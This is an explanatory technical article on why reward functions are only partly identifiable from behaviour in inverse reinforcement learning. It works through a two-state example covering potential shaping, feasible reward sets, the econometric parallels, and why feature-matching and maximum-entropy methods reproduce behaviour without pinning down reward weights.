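# Identifiability of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

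## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a large total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches an agent that already behaves in a settled way, assumes that the behaviour serves a reward function, and tries to work out which one.

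People want to recover a reward function for two different reasons. Engineers often cannot write down the reward for a task that anyone can demonstrate. Rawat and Rust (2026) mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field and its older counterpart in econometrics. Scientists may simply want to know what an animal or a person is trying to achieve. These two uses have different requirements because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a learner that copies an agent perfectly may still be wrong about its aims.

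### The agent and its world

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, both from finite sets. The transition dynamics T(s′|s,a) give the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward r(s,a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and the value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onward.

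Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate (2024) do so in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that averaging over the next state gives an r(s,a) with the same values, but only for one set of transition dynamics. A reward of the form r(s,a) is therefore enough as long as the dynamics stay fixed.

To infer a reward from a policy, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy. One option is perfect optimality, where the agent always takes an action with the highest expected discounted reward. Such an agent typically has a single best action in each state, so, as Rawat and Rust note, the model cannot explain why two people in the same observed state act differently. The agent's choices also change abruptly rather than smoothly as the reward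 changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore use an agent that also gets a bonus for randomness, as does much of the theory.

That agent's policy is the soft-optimal policy (or maximum causal entropy policy). It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH, where H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in that state. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and log 2, about 0.693, when the agent tosses a fair coin between two actions. The weight λ is the temperature. Three equations fix the policy:

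Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. V(s) is a smoothed maximum of these values over actions, and it includes the entropy bonus. The third line converts the values into action probabilities, which rise exponentially with Q. As λ falls towards 0, the smoothed maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the agent becomes optimal. As λ grows, the agent gets closer to choosing uniformly at random.

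Rawat and Rust find it odd, from an economist's standpoint, that an agent would value randomness, and they show that the soft-optimal formulas do not require it to. The agent can instead optimise perfectly but have passing preferences that the observer cannot see, represented by a fresh random shock to the appeal of each action at each step. If these shocks follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the observer sees exactly the soft-optimal probabilities.

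A Boltzmann-rational policy applies the same exponential rule, but to the ordinary optimal values. A Boltzmann-rational agent acts noisily now but plans as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas a soft-optimal agent allows for its own later randomness when it plans. Skalse and Abate illustrate the soft-optimal agent's caution with two train routes. One is direct, and the other is slightly faster but has several changes and becomes slower if the traveller misses one. A traveller who knows they make mistakes may sensibly take the direct train.

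### A two-state example

Consider an example with two states, L and R. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the other state, and the chosen action always succeeds. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The true reward is 1 for every step that starts in R and 0 for every step that starts in L, regardless of the action.

Since both states offer the same two destinations, their value equations differ only in the reward:

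V(L) = 0 + log[exp(0.9 V(L)) + exp(0.9 V(R))]

V(R) = 1 + log[exp(0.9 V(L)) + exp(0.9 V(R))]

Subtracting one from the other gives V(R) − V(L) = 1. Putting V(R) = V(L) + 1 into the first equation gives V(L) = 0.9 V(L) + log(1 + exp(0.9)). The logarithm is 1.241, so V(L) = 12.41 and V(R) = 13.41.

From either state, heading for R is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 more than heading for L. In both states, the agent therefore heads for R with probability exp(0.9)/(1 + exp(0.9)) = 2.460/3.460 = 0.711 and for L with probability 0.289.

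The values include an entropy bonus, which is why they exceed the 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 that an agent would collect by staying in R forever. Of the 12.41 that the agent expects from L, 6.40 is reward and 6.01 is bonus.

A perfectly optimal agent in this world moves out of L at once and never leaves R. Its values are 9 in L and 10 in R, which also differ by 1, so a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 moves from L to R with the same probability as the soft-optimal agent, 0.711. This match is specific to the example. If R had a second, identical way to stay, its soft-optimal value would rise because the agent could act more randomly there, and a soft-optimal agent would leave L with probability 0.807. The ordinary optimal values would not change, so a Boltzmann-rational agent would still leave L with probability 0.711.

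### Identifiability

Suppose an observer sees only the stays and moves. The observer can estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the dynamics by counting where the actions lead. Cao and colleagues show that both estimates converge to the true values as the observer sees more data, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state and trying every action. They then ask whether an observer who knows the policy, dynamics, discount factor and temperature exactly can work out r.

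A reward function is identifiable if no other reward function would have produced the same data under the assumed behavioural model. If two reward functions produce the same policy in the same environment, the data have the same distribution under both, whatever the sample size. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that no estimator using only those data can tell them apart.

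Full identifiability is rare, so results usually establish a weaker form of it. Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies and group the rewards that it maps to the same policy. The group for an observed policy is its feasible reward set. The policy identifies the reward "up to" a family of changes, such as adding a constant, if those changes can turn any reward in the set into any other reward in the set, but never into one outside it.

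The answer depends on the behavioural model as well as on the world. Double the reward in the two-state example, so that a step begun in R pays 2. A perfectly optimal agent behaves exactly as before, and its behaviour cannot reveal the doubling. A soft-optimal agent now heads for R with probability 0.858, so an observer who knows that the temperature is 1 can detect the change. (An observer who does not know the temperature cannot, since doubling the reward and the temperature together brings back 0.711.)

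### Degrees of recovery

"The learner recovered the reward" can mean at least four things, and papers do not always specify which. From weakest to strongest, the possible claims are that the inferred reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward, ranks all policies in the same order, is the same function up to a constant, or has the same weights. Each claim implies the ones before it.

Sharing an optimal policy with the true reward is a weak requirement, because a reward can meet it and still rank other policies wrongly. In the two-state world, consider a false reward that gives 1 for staying in R, −1 for moving out of R and 0 for any action in L. Its optimal policy is the same as the true reward's, which is to go to R and stay there. Now compare two bad policies that start in L, one that alternates between the states forever and one that never leaves L. The alternating policy has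 a return of 4.74 under the true reward and −4.74 under the false one, while the other policy has a return of 0 under both, so the ranking flips. Such a reward is adequate if someone will compute the exact optimum and use it in the same world.

Training seldom reaches the exact optimum, so the order of imperfect policies matters too. If a reward function ranks all policies correctly by expected discounted reward, a designer can use it to determine which of two imperfect robots is better. Skalse and Abate treat correct ranking as a separate and stricter standard than agreement on which policies are optimal. Meeting this standard still does not determine the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged.

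Recovering the reward function up to a constant fixes its scale, so an observer knows how much more a step in R is worth than a step in L and can compare that difference with a fee, a delay or another person's reward. The unknown constant doesn't matter for most purposes, because adding c to every reward in the example adds 10c to the value of every policy and changes no choice. Cao and colleagues remark that nobody can expect to do better without directly observing the agent's reward or value in at least one state.

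The weights are the coefficients on known features in a linear reward, or the parameters when the reward is a neural network. Different weights can give the same function. Suppose a lamp is always lit when the agent is in R and never when it is in L. A weight of 1 on "in R", a weight of 1 on "lamp lit", and a weight of 0.5 on each all describe the true reward. An analyst can learn from the right weights what the agent cares about and at what rate it trades one good for another. The choice of weights also starts to matter for prediction if the lamp ever goes out in R. With large networks, hardly anyone wants the individual weights. Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences that Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model has 360 million parameters, and its success was a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

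### Imitation and the aims behind it

For imitation, only the policy matters. A learner can fit it directly to recorded pairs of states and actions without assuming that the demonstrator optimises anything. Inferring a reward first can still help, partly because, in tasks that need planning, a reward function is often much shorter to describe than the policy it leads to (McGill University lecture slides, 2024). But an incorrect reward may still produce a good policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, although the algorithm might never recover that reward.

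Someone who wants to know an agent's goals, or to predict its behavior in a changed world, must be stricter about which reward function is recovered. For the case of prediction, Cao and colleagues appeal to the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the regularities in an economic model come from people's optimal decision rules, which shift when circumstances shift, so a new government policy will upset the regularities used to forecast its effects.

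Suppose the two-state agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step it begins in R. An imitator that has learned only that the agent heads for R with probability 0.711 can't account for the penalty and will keep predicting 0.711. An observer who knows the true reward can subtract the penalty, find that both states now give zero reward, and correctly predict a probability of 0.5. If the discount factor is lowered to 0.5 instead, the values of R and L still differ by 1, but the advantage of heading for R shrinks to 0.5 and the probability falls to 0.622. This second change is a harder test of an inferred reward, because some false rewards that reproduce the original 0.711 also give the right prediction under the penalty but fail when the discount factor changes.

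Economists make the same distinction between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which try to infer the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had varied so little that past behaviour gave almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax and simulated the effects of new ones. In their simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Such a forecast requires stronger assumptions than a summary of behaviour does, because it relies on people being roughly as rational as assumed and on the inferred preferences being the right ones.

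In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by watching an optimal controller, and the McGill University slides credit him with solving the single-input case. Economists took up related problems in the 1970s, and in 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, which gave the same probabilities as the soft-optimal policy. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the inverse question to machine learning and, according to Cao and colleagues, already saw that it has no unique answer. In 2000 Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the first treatment for Markov decision processes. Their abstract names both purposes, acquiring a skill from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system optimises. They characterised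 the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal before offering any algorithm for choosing one.

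## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour?

Even if an observer knows the two-state agent's policy, the dynamics and the discount factor exactly, many reward functions fit its behaviour. Some differ from the true reward only in scale or by an added constant, but others imply that the agent likes different things.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* began with a simple case, a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. Write r for the list of state rewards, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a for the matrix when it takes action a in every state. I is the identity matrix. In the form that Amin and Singh (2016) give in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

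(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r adds up the reward now, the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on, which gives the value of each state under π. The condition therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the agent's chosen action as under any other. The immediate reward drops out of the condition because the agent collects it whichever action it takes; Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof.

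In the two-state example, the optimal policy moves to R and stays there. Under that policy, R has value 10r(R) and L has value r(L) + 9r(R), so the condition reduces to r(R) ≥ r(L). The true rewards of 1 in R and 0 in L satisfy it, as do 100 in R and 0 in L, −5 in R and −6 in L, and 0 in both.

Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to a state reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes which policies are optimal in any environment. They compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents. They call this ambiguity "representational" and consider it superficial. They worry more about "experimental" ambiguity, where two rewards both fit the observed behaviour but would lead to different behaviour in another environment.

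The pair 0 and 0 is harder to rule out. An agent with the same reward in every state is indifferent, so any behaviour is optimal for it, and no number of further experiments can eliminate that explanation. Amin and Singh point out that a learner cannot reliably recognise such an agent either, because it might happen to behave exactly like one with real preferences. An algorithm that always identified the indifferent agent would then misjudge the other. Amin and Singh therefore do not require the learner to identify this case. Noisy behaviour makes it possible to rule out a constant reward. A soft-optimal agent with such a reward would choose each action in the two-state world with probability 0.5, so an observed probability of 0.711 excludes it.

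If the reward can also depend on the action, one can explain a policy by rewarding the agent for whatever it does. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are positive for the observed action in each state and zero for all other actions. If the positive amount is the same in every state, the observed policy collects the largest available reward at every step, so it is optimal. A reward of this kind can be constructed for any deterministic policy.

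### Potential shaping

A less obvious family of changes comes from work on designing rewards. Designers often add bonuses to help an agent learn, but these sometimes backfire. Suppose a designer wants the two-state agent to get to R quickly and adds a bonus of 2 for every move from L to R. An optimal agent that starts in R will then leave and return repeatedly, because doing so is worth (1 + 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.81) = 14.74, while staying in R is worth only 10.

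Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known bugs of this sort, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, to bonuses that do not come from a potential. A potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the present state:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms sum to

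Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The discounted sum of the shaping terms telescopes because each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted, with the same discount, on departure. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes as the path gets longer, provided that the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't control its starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, whatever the dynamics.

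We can shape the true reward by giving R a potential of 1 and L a potential of 0. A step from R to R then earns 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, a step from R to L earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a step from L to R earns 0.9, and staying in L earns 0. This shaped reward, which we call the heading reward, gives 0.9 for each action that leads to R and nothing for being in R.

Both states have a value of 12.41 under the heading reward, so an agent with this reward gains 0.9 immediately by heading for R and nothing more from being there. An agent with the true reward gains nothing immediately but reaches a state whose value is 1 higher, which is worth 0.9 after one step of discounting. Heading for R has the same advantage of 0.9 under both rewards, so both agents do it with probability 0.711.

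Raising R's potential to 10 gives a shaped reward of 9 for moving into R, −9 for moving out, and 0 for staying in either state. This "crossing reward" is an even odder explanation, but it also produces 0.711. Like the designer's faulty scheme, it gives a large bonus for entering R, but the penalty for leaving removes any gain from moving back and forth.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every step of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, so it is too strong to say that shaping adds nothing around a loop. For example, if both states in a two-state loop have a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, every step earns an extra −9 + 10 = 1. This favours no policy, because every policy receives the same extra total. The example also shows that adding a constant reward is a special case of potential shaping. In tasks that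 end, the leftover potential of the last state must also not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of terminal states to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, for any added reward that does not come from a potential, there are some dynamics and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal after the change was optimal before it. Apart from positive scaling, shaping is therefore the only change that preserves optimal behaviour in every environment. An observer who has seen one agent in one environment must consider a larger set of changes, because a change that leaves behaviour the same there can still alter it in another environment.

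The theorem concerns optimal policies, but the same shift occurs for noisy agents. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the soft-optimal value Q(s,a) of every action in state s. The differences between the actions' values do not change, so the agent chooses each action with the same probability as before.

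### Unseen outcomes, states and actions

A reward that depends on the next state has a further source of ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution. This changes how the reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value the same for every state and action.

Suppose an attempt to leave L worked only 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 4 for failure would average to zero (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4), so an agent that maximises expected reward would act as if neither existed. In the original example, actions always succeed, so the only rewards that can change in this way without affecting behaviour are those for impossible events. The reward for choosing to stay in L but landing in R could be a million or minus a million, and it would not matter unless the dynamics changed to make that event possible. A reward written as r(s,a) avoids this ambiguity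 because it does not depend on the next state.

Many rewards also fit the same behaviour because the agent never visits some states. A perfectly optimal agent that starts in R stays there, so the observer never sees what it would do in L. Moving from L to R might have a reward of −1,000, and the agent's behaviour would not show this. When the observer has only a trajectory, Amin and Singh count a reward as consistent if some way of filling in the missing choices makes the whole policy optimal. Many rewards pass this lenient test. A soft-optimal agent leaves fewer choices unobserved because it eventually tries every action, but its behaviour still gives no information about states it cannot reach.

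### Every reward behind a noisy policy

For a soft-optimal agent, Cao and colleagues describe the whole feasible reward set with one formula. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 establishes that the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function, and that it is the only reward that has both.

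One direction follows from rearranging the equations for the soft-optimal policy to isolate the reward. This gives the formula, with the reward's own value function as v.

The other direction is more surprising, because the observer can pick v without regard to any agent, and it still turns out to be the value function of the reward that it defines. To see why, put the formula into the equation for the value function:

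λ log Σₐ exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s)

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the equation, and we still need to show that it is the only solution. Cao and colleagues subtract v from the reward's actual value function and look at the state where the difference is smallest. By Jensen's inequality, the difference there is at least γ times an average of the differences at the possible next states. That average can't be below the smallest difference, so the smallest difference is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, it can't be negative. A similar argument shows that the largest difference can't be positive, so the value function equals v in every state.

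For the two-state agent, the formula starts from log 0.711 = −0.341 for heading to R and log 0.289 = −1.241 for heading to L. Different choices of v then give the rewards below.

| Reward | v(L) | v(R) | Stay in L | L to R | R to L | Stay in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 12.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heading reward | 12.41 | 12.41 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Crossing reward | 12.41 | 3.41 | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
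| Logarithm of the policy | 0 | 0 | −1.241 | −0.341 | −1.241 | −0.341 |

Counting unknowns gives the size of the ambiguity. With n states and k actions, a reward r(s,a) consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, since they must sum to 1, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. In the example, there are four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers remain free. One is the harmless constant. The other determines whether the agent likes being in R, going to R or crossing the border. In general, 1/k of the numbers in the reward stay undetermined, which is half with two actions and a tenth with ten. More data of the same kind will not reduce the ambiguity, but an extra assumption may, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

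Many rewards explain the same behaviour because action probabilities show only how much better one action is than another in the same state. Cao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Q(s,a), which combines the immediate reward with the value the agent expects later. With a discount factor of 0.9, an advantage of 0.9 could come from a reward of 0.9 now or an expected reward of 1 at the next step, and the policy would be the same.

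### The economists' count

Economists had measured this freedom almost twenty years earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied agents who optimise perfectly and have temporary preferences that an observer cannot see. They credit John Rust with showing in 1994 that such models are generally not identified, and set out to find "their exact degree of underidentification".

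Their method builds on a result by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who showed that once the observer fixes a distribution for the hidden preferences, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences between the values of its alternatives. Magnac and Thesmar then show that the observer must also supply the discount factor and the present and future payoffs of one reference alternative. Given all of these, exactly one set of payoffs for the other alternatives fits the data. If the observer supplies something different, the other payoffs can be changed to fit the data just as well. In a stationary world like the two-state one, the payoffs of the reference alternative amount to one number per state, the same count that Cao and colleagues reached.

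The recovered reward depends on the choice of reference. An economist who assumes that heading for L has zero reward in both states will recover the heading reward, while one who assumes that staying put has zero reward will recover the crossing reward. Both assumptions are false, because the agent receives a reward of 1 for every action in R, but neither economist could detect the mistake from the agent's behaviour.

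The data don't determine the discount factor either. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 observation that any model of a forward-looking agent produces the same choices as some model of an agent that cares only about the present. For example, an agent that ignored the future and received the heading reward, 0.9 for each action leading to R, would also head for R with probability 0.711.

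Some quantities are the same for every choice of v. Magnac and Thesmar show that once the observer has fixed the discount factor and the distribution of hidden preferences, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first plan, the agent takes some alternative now and the reference alternative next. In the second, it takes the reference alternative both times. Under either plan, it behaves optimally afterwards. In the example, with heading for L as the reference, the two plans for an agent in L are to go to R and come back, or to stay in L for two steps. The round trip earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward, 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 under the heading reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the crossing reward. Staying earns 0 under all three. The difference is the same under each reward because both plans begin and end in the same state, so the potentials cancel.

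### Continuous worlds and events of probability zero

Cao and colleagues proved their theorem for finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for soft-optimal agents that act for a fixed number of steps. They find that two bounded rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference is the sum of a shaping term and a term that is zero with probability 1 along the agent's path.

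The extra term is there because single points usually have probability zero in a continuous space. If a car's distance from the kerb varies continuously, the chance that it is ever exactly 1.5 metres is zero, so the reward at that distance could be anything. Ruling this out requires assuming that the reward is continuous, or something similar.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the events with probability zero do not depend on the unknown reward, so the result is not circular. For any bounded reward, the soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability density, so the same events have probability zero under all such policies. In a finite world, these events are visits to states that the agent cannot reach.

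They also give a useful test for whether a change to the reward is invisible. Treat the change as a reward in its own right and ask whether it makes any action that the agent might take better or worse than another. If it doesn't, the agent's behaviour will not reveal it. The change that turns the true reward into the crossing reward is 9 for moving from L to R, −10 for moving from R to L, −1 for staying in R and 0 for staying in L. An agent with only this reward would lose 10 from R and break even from L whatever it did. It could leave R at once and pay 10, or stay forever and pay 1 per step, which comes to the same discounted total. (The two-state world has no last step, but the test works there in the same way.)

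### What each kind of agent gives away

The size of the feasible reward set depends on the behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate compare the three most common models. For a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution (Theorems 45 and 46).

The remaining ambiguity has the same form in both models, but an observer cannot necessarily swap one model for the other. In the variation where R has a second way to stay, the two agents behave differently under the same reward. An observer would therefore infer different rewards from the same policy, depending on the model.

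Every reward in the set ranks all policies in the same order, which makes the ambiguity milder than it looks from the table. The order is preserved because shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and redistribution leaves it unchanged. Starting from L, for example, the policy that alternates between the states forever has a return of 4.74 under the true, heading and crossing rewards, and the policy that never leaves L has a return of 0 under all three. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is unproblematic if the model is correct and the inferred reward is used only in the environment where the learner found it. They cannot guarantee this if the dynamics or the discount factor change.

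An observer can infer the scale of the reward from a noisy policy only if they know the policy's temperature. If they assume a temperature of 2 when it is 1, they will infer rewards twice as large as the true ones, though these rewards still rank policies correctly.

Perfectly optimal agents reveal less about their rewards. By Theorem 47, two rewards have the same optimal actions exactly when they differ by what Skalse and Abate call an optimality-preserving transformation. Under such a transformation, the new optimal values can be any function ψ of states. Each action that is optimal in state s gets a reward that, added to the discounted expected ψ of the next state, equals ψ(s). Every other action can have any reward that makes this sum less than ψ(s).

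The false reward from the discussion of policy rankings is of this kind, with ψ(L) = 9 and ψ(R) = 10. It gives 1 for staying in R, −1 for moving out of R and 0 for any action in L. The reward for leaving R could be −1 or −1,000 without changing the behaviour of an optimal agent, which never leaves. A noisy agent's behaviour does provide some information about this value, because the frequency of its mistakes depends on how much reward they lose. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour fails to determine the ranking of policies in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. There are special cases where it does determine the ranking, such as when every action is optimal in every state, but they consider these marginal.

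Even this result assumes that the observer sees every optimal action in each state. Often several actions are equally good, and an agent may choose among them by habit. Suppose an agent with no preference between L and R always heads for R. An observer who infers that the agent prefers R, and then computes the optimal policy for that reward, will wrongly conclude that staying in L is a mistake.

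## Why is behaviour easier to reproduce than reward weights are to recover?

With many states, a learner cannot estimate a separate reward for each one, so many methods assume a linear reward, w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a), where each φ is a known feature, such as whether a car is in the right lane, and each w is its weight. The learner then has to find only k weights, but it can reproduce an agent's behaviour almost perfectly even when its estimates of those weights are badly wrong.

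### Matching feature counts

Apprenticeship learning, the method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, depends on this gap. Under a linear reward, the expected return of a policy is w·μ, where μ lists the policy's feature counts, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature. Suppose the expert's counts are μ_E and the learner finds a policy whose counts μ lie within a distance ε of them. For any weights with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the two returns then differ by

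|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The bound holds for all such weights at once, including the expert's, so the learner never needs to know what the expert's weights are.

Two features are enough to describe the two-state world: "in R", with weight w₁, and "action leads to R", with weight w₂. The true reward has weights (1, 0). An agent that starts in L and heads for R with probability 0.711 has a discounted count of 6.40 for being in R and 7.11 for heading there. Any other policy with the same two counts earns as much as this agent, whatever the values of w₁ and w₂.

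To find a matching policy, the algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops once the widest margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has nearly the same feature counts as the expert. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. The weights in each round are used only to find behaviour that the collection lacks.

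Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With at least

2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, the learner's return falls short of the expert's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, a shortfall of 1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1,750 trajectories. The number of states does not enter the formula. The theorem bounds the performance of the policy, and there is no matching theorem for the weights.

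In one of their experiments, they taught a simulated car five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the learned policy did the same. Its reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right lane. The driver never entered either outer lane, so the demonstration was no evidence that the driver disliked the right lane nearly twice as much as the left.

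### The maximum entropy gradient

Many different policies can have the same feature counts, so matching them does not settle how the learner should behave. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the counts and is otherwise as random as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ has probability

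P(ζ) = exp(w·f_ζ)/Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_ζ exp(w·f_ζ)

The learner fits the weights by maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrated paths. If f̃ is the average of their feature totals, this quantity is

L(w) = w·f̃ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ_ζ f_ζ exp(w·f_ζ)/Z(w), which is the average of the feature totals under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ

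or observed counts minus expected counts. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on motorways, and it stops when the counts agree.

The expected counts depend on the weights only through the behaviour that the weights produce. Every weight vector that reproduces the observed behaviour therefore matches the observed counts, so the gradient of L(w) is zero there. Because L(w) is concave, the learner cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum, but several weight vectors may reach the global maximum, and L(w) does not distinguish between them.

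The maximum entropy principle therefore determines which behaviour to predict but not the weights. Ziebart and colleagues describe recovering an agent's exact weights as an ill-posed problem. They tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for an earlier method, maximum margin planning, and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. The method predicted routes well, but the test could not measure whether it had found the drivers' true weights, because nobody knew them.

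When actions have random outcomes, the path formula is only an approximation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the same gradient holds exactly for a soft-optimal agent with a fixed number of steps, because the derivative of the agent's value with respect to a weight is the expected count of the corresponding feature. The discounted two-state world has the same property, with V(L) = 10 log(1 + exp(0.9w₁ + w₂)). At the true weights, the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 6.40 and 7.11, the two counts above.

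### A line of equivalent weights

With these features, the two states differ in value by V(R) − V(L) = w₁. An agent that heads for R gains w₂ immediately and 0.9w₁ from the next step onward. The log-odds of heading for R rather than L (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are therefore 0.9w₁ + w₂.

The true weights (1, 0) give log-odds of 0.9. So do (0, 0.9), which is the heading reward, and (−1, 1.8). An agent with the last pair dislikes being in R and loses 1 for every step it begins there. It goes to R anyway because each action that leads there earns 1.8. The crossing reward lies further out, at (−9, 9). All four agents head for R with probability 0.711, and all four weight vectors lie on the line

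0.9w₁ + w₂ = 0.9

Moving along this line is potential shaping, with a potential on R.

A learner cannot tell from the feature counts where on the line its weights should be. An agent that starts in L can be in R only if its previous action led there, so under any policy the discounted count for "in R" is 0.9 times the count for "action leads to R". Any gap between observed and expected counts is therefore a multiple of (0.9, 1). This vector is at right angles to the line, so gradient steps never move the weights along it.

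Statisticians describe the same problem with the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood of the data falls as the parameters move away from their best values. For n decisions it is

n × 0.711 × 0.289 × [[0.81, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The first row of the matrix is 0.9 times the second, so the matrix has rank one. The data carry information only about the combination 0.9w₁ + w₂, not about where the weights lie along a line on which that combination is constant.

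After a thousand decisions, the observer can estimate the probability of heading for R with a standard error of √(0.711 × 0.289/1000) = 0.014, and 0.9w₁ + w₂ with a standard error of 0.07. After a million decisions, these standard errors fall to 0.00045 and 0.002, but the observer still cannot tell whether w₁ is 1, 0 or −9.

### Choosing a point on the line

An algorithm has to return one weight vector, so it needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Maximum margin planning, as Oh's slides describe it, looks for the shortest weight vector under which the expert beats every alternative by a required margin. In the two-state world, the difference in counts between any two policies with the same starting state is a multiple of (0.9, 1), so the shortest weight vector also points in that direction. Scaled to lie on the line, it is (0.447, 0.497).

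A maximum entropy learner that starts from zero weights climbs in the same direction and reaches the same point. If it started from (−5, 0), it would stop at (−2.3, 3.0) instead, and its user would conclude that the agent dislikes R.

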